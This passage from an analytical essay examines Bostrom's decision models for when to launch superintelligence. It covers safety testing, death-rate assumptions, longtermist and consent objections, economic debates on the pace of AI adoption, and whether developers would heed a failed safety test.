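In the models above, the agent knows the risk exactly, but in Bostrom's last model it has to rely on tests. The agent initially thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, an average of 50. Research lowers the true risk, whatever it is, and a test takes place each time the risk has fallen by another fifth. In the scenario in the table, the first three tests come after about 2, 7 and 20 months, and the fourth only after six years.

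A system's probability of failing a test equals its current risk, so a system with a 16 per cent risk passes 84 per cent of the time and one with a 64 per cent risk passes 36 per cent. The average risk is 40 per cent by the time of the first test. A pass lowers it to about 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. If the system passes all three early tests, the average risk is about 8.5 per cent, compared with 26 per cent at the same date without any tests.

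These tests can identify a terrible system, but they are poor at distinguishing a fairly safe system from a moderately dangerous one. A system with a 10 per cent risk is 4.5 times as likely to pass as one with an 80 per cent risk, but only 1.125 times as likely as one with a 20 per cent risk. If risks of 10 and 20 per cent were equally likely at the start, ten passes in a row would shift the odds to only about 3 to 1 in favour of 10 per cent.

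The agent no longer picks a launch date in advance. It picks a policy, which is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it fails. Bostrom compared the best such policy with the best fixed pause:

| Scenario | Average pause without tests | With tests | Average launch risk without tests | With tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI now, 5% progress in the third stage | 3.9 years | 5.1 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.6% |
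| AGI now, 10% progress in the third stage | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 3.0% |
| AGI in 5 years, 10% progress before it and in the third stage | 1.5 years | 3.0 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| AGI in 20 years, 10% progress before it and in the third stage | 0.3 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

In the second scenario, testing slightly increases the average risk at launch. Without tests, the agent waits more than six years in case the system is one of the dangerous ones. With tests, it can stop waiting when the system passes. This saves two years on average, which outweighs the extra 1.5 percentage points of risk.

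Bostrom attributes the small gains to his assumption that tests are rare and insensitive. The figure in the last scenario is low partly because twenty years of research have already removed most of the risk by then, so a test result seldom changes what the agent should do.

### How much depends on the death rate

Nobody knows the starting risk or how quickly research would lower it. The death rate seems easier to estimate, but the 2.5 per cent a year in Bostrom's models is doubtful for short delays. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.76 per cent of the world's population a year, less than a third of that rate. Both rates are compatible with an average of 40 more years of life, because most people die old, whereas the models spread deaths evenly over time. The models therefore include far too many deaths in the next few years.

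With an $m$ of 0.0076 and a starting risk of 20 per cent, the simplified rule gives a wait of 5.2 years instead of 2.9 when $k$ is 0.5. When $k$ is 0.05, the agent should wait about eight years instead of launching at once. These waits are slightly too long, because the people now alive would age during them. The same change weakens the case for bringing AGI forward by four years, because about 3 per cent of people would die in that time instead of 10 per cent, and 3 per cent is only just more than the added risk.

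People also differ widely from the average. A healthy 20-year-old already has the low death rate that Bostrom expects after a successful launch, so loses almost nothing by waiting a few years, but would die if a launch went wrong. Someone with eight years to live has a yearly chance of death of about 12.5 per cent. If $k$ is 0.5, that person should accept any launch risk below 20 per cent. Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, and argues that a society that gives priority to the worst off should launch sooner.

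Overconfidence about the starting risk does more damage than excessive doubt, at least in the main example. Suppose the true risk is 20 per cent and $k$ is 0.5, and take Bostrom's death rate:

- A developer who knows the true risk waits 2.9 years, which gives each person an 89 per cent chance of being alive after a successful launch.
- A developer who believes the risk is 4 per cent launches at once, and the chance is 80 per cent.
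- A developer who believes it is 50 per cent waits 4.7 years, and the chance is 87 per cent.

### Other ways to live longer

Bostrom's case for hurrying weakens if people can live much longer without superintelligence. He tests this by supposing that the death rate during the pause drops to the level he expects after a successful launch. In the scenario where AGI is available now and the starting risk is 50 per cent, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. If people also discount the future by 1.5 per cent a year instead of 3, the best pause is about 15 years.

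If people were confident that medicine would cut the death rate from ageing by 90 per cent within five years, most could expect to live through a long delay. Bostrom says it might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching, by which time research might have removed nearly all the risk.

He does not estimate how likely this is, which leaves a gap in the argument. He thinks AI short of AGI would probably not reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach billions of people. But the same obstacles would slow treatments invented by a superintelligence, and in his models the death rate drops on the day of launch. If both improvements came later, the benefit of an early launch would be smaller and less certain than 1,400 years suggests.

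### People who do not exist yet

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to consider only people now alive. Bostrom's earlier work helped to found longtermism, and Haggstrom accuses him of setting up a convenient defence that lets him publish conclusions favouring haste and, when challenged, reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. The complaint is partly about tactics, and Bostrom states the restriction openly in his subtitle. It is reasonable to work out one view at a time, but a policymaker who remembers only the example of the heart patient will miss the most important assumption, which is that the analysis counts only people now alive.

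Under the simplified rule, the best wait also depends heavily on $m$. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, $m$ is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys humanity. If that chance is 0.1 per cent and the launch risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is 9 years instead of 2.9 with a $k$ of 0.5, and 46 years instead of none with a $k$ of 0.05.

Even on this view, delay carries risk. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered diseases, so delay reduces the total risk only if the risk from AI is high relative to the other risks. If other dangers had a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, the 46 years would fall to less than four.

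Most people probably care about future generations as well as themselves. Suppose that launching superintelligence now carries a 50 per cent risk of extinction, and that this risk falls by 5 per cent of its value each year. By Bostrom's formula, the best launch date for people now alive is in about 9 years, when the risk is still 32 per cent. If they had a modest concern for future generations and gave up a tenth of their life expectancy to protect them, they could wait about 22 years, by which time the risk would be half as high, at 16 per cent.

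Bostrom says that his risk figure can also stand for the share of people a launch is expected to kill. In his models, a 32 per cent chance that everyone dies is therefore as bad as the certain death of 32 per cent of people. Hardly anyone would treat these as the same, because the first might end humanity and the second means knowingly killing more than two billion people so that the others can live longer.

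Haggstrom also objects that the models reduce people's preferences to the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, and suggests that wanting more time for one's grandchildren roughly cancels out wanting an early rescue for one's grandparents. The models still leave out people who want humanity to continue, or who don't want to live for a thousand years.

The other complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks a developer should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before launching, though he accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban. This matters for the comparison with surgery because a heart patient decides for herself and risks only her own life, while a developer who launches superintelligence risks the lives of eight billion people, most of whom have not been consulted.

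### Learning by waiting and learning by use

In Bostrom's models, people learn about a system's safety before they use it. Economists have also asked when to start using AI in general, including much weaker systems, and they disagree about where knowledge of its safety comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a technology that raises productivity across many industries but might do serious harm. Society learns about the harm over time, and an industry that has adopted the technology may be unable to give it up. They find that adoption should start slowly and speed up as long as no bad news arrives. If the possible damage grows in proportion to the benefits, a more powerful technology calls for slower adoption. Unregulated companies would adopt it too fast because they do not bear all of the damage.

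Joshua Gans replied in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) that this conclusion depends on how society learns about harms. If harms appear only when people use the technology, waiting reveals nothing about them, and faster adoption exposes them sooner. This argument for faster adoption is stronger when people can stop using the technology.

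A small example shows where they part. Suppose a technology would be useful for ten years and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. In full use it gains 10 a year if it is safe and loses 60 a year if it is harmful. Society gets a clear answer at the end of the first year, and can then stop:

| Policy | Answer comes with time | Answer comes only from use |
|---|---|---|
| Full use at once | 68 | 68 |
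| Use at a tenth of full scale for a year | 71.6 | 71.6 |
| No use for a year, then full use unless there is bad news | 72 | 60 |

Holding off is the best of the three options if we can learn whether the capability is harmful just by waiting, because of the same quasi-option value as in the gene drive example. It is the worst if we can find out only by using the capability. A small trial does well in both cases, provided that it reveals the same harms as full use. If only full use is informative, Gans is right to advise going faster.

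All of this assumes society can stop after a year. If it can't, immediate full use has an expected value of −40, since a harmful technology would lose 60 a year for the whole decade. Gans's argument is therefore convincing for faulty customer-service software, which a company can switch off. It is not very convincing for a launch that might kill everyone, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. People can still learn from using weaker systems, but a superintelligence may fail in ways those systems did not.

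### Would anyone obey a failed test?

Bostrom stresses that a safety test is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the result. If AGI is available now and later progress is 5 per cent a year, the best average wait for a system with a starting risk of 95 per cent is more than eight years. But he estimates that the leading developer is only a few months ahead of its rivals. The first test comes after about two months, and a developer that will launch in the third month regardless of the result gains nothing from it.

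Bostrom considers three ways to make a longer pause possible. A leading developer can use its lead to take extra precautions, which needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. A government can impose a moratorium, which can last longer but may push the work abroad or into the military. An international ban could prevent this, but states might cheat, and the body enforcing it might become oppressive. He also warns of an overhang. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance very suddenly when the pause ends. He prefers a short pause late in development, perhaps with the United States and China both suspending large training runs while inspectors check that the machines are idle.

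A developer is more likely to act on a bad test result when it would lose little by waiting. If a company's newest model fails internal tests while the previous version is already on sale, shelving the new model means giving up only its improvements over the old one. The loss is much larger if a rival would overtake the company during the delay, which gives the company a motive to explain the failure away.

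Decision-makers can also delay a launch even after the system passes its test. Most of them will be neither very old nor very ill, so they can wait a little longer without much personal risk. By the agreed date, others with the same reason to postpone the launch again may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would normally prevent such delays, but that they could happen if a single developer or an international body controlled the launch.
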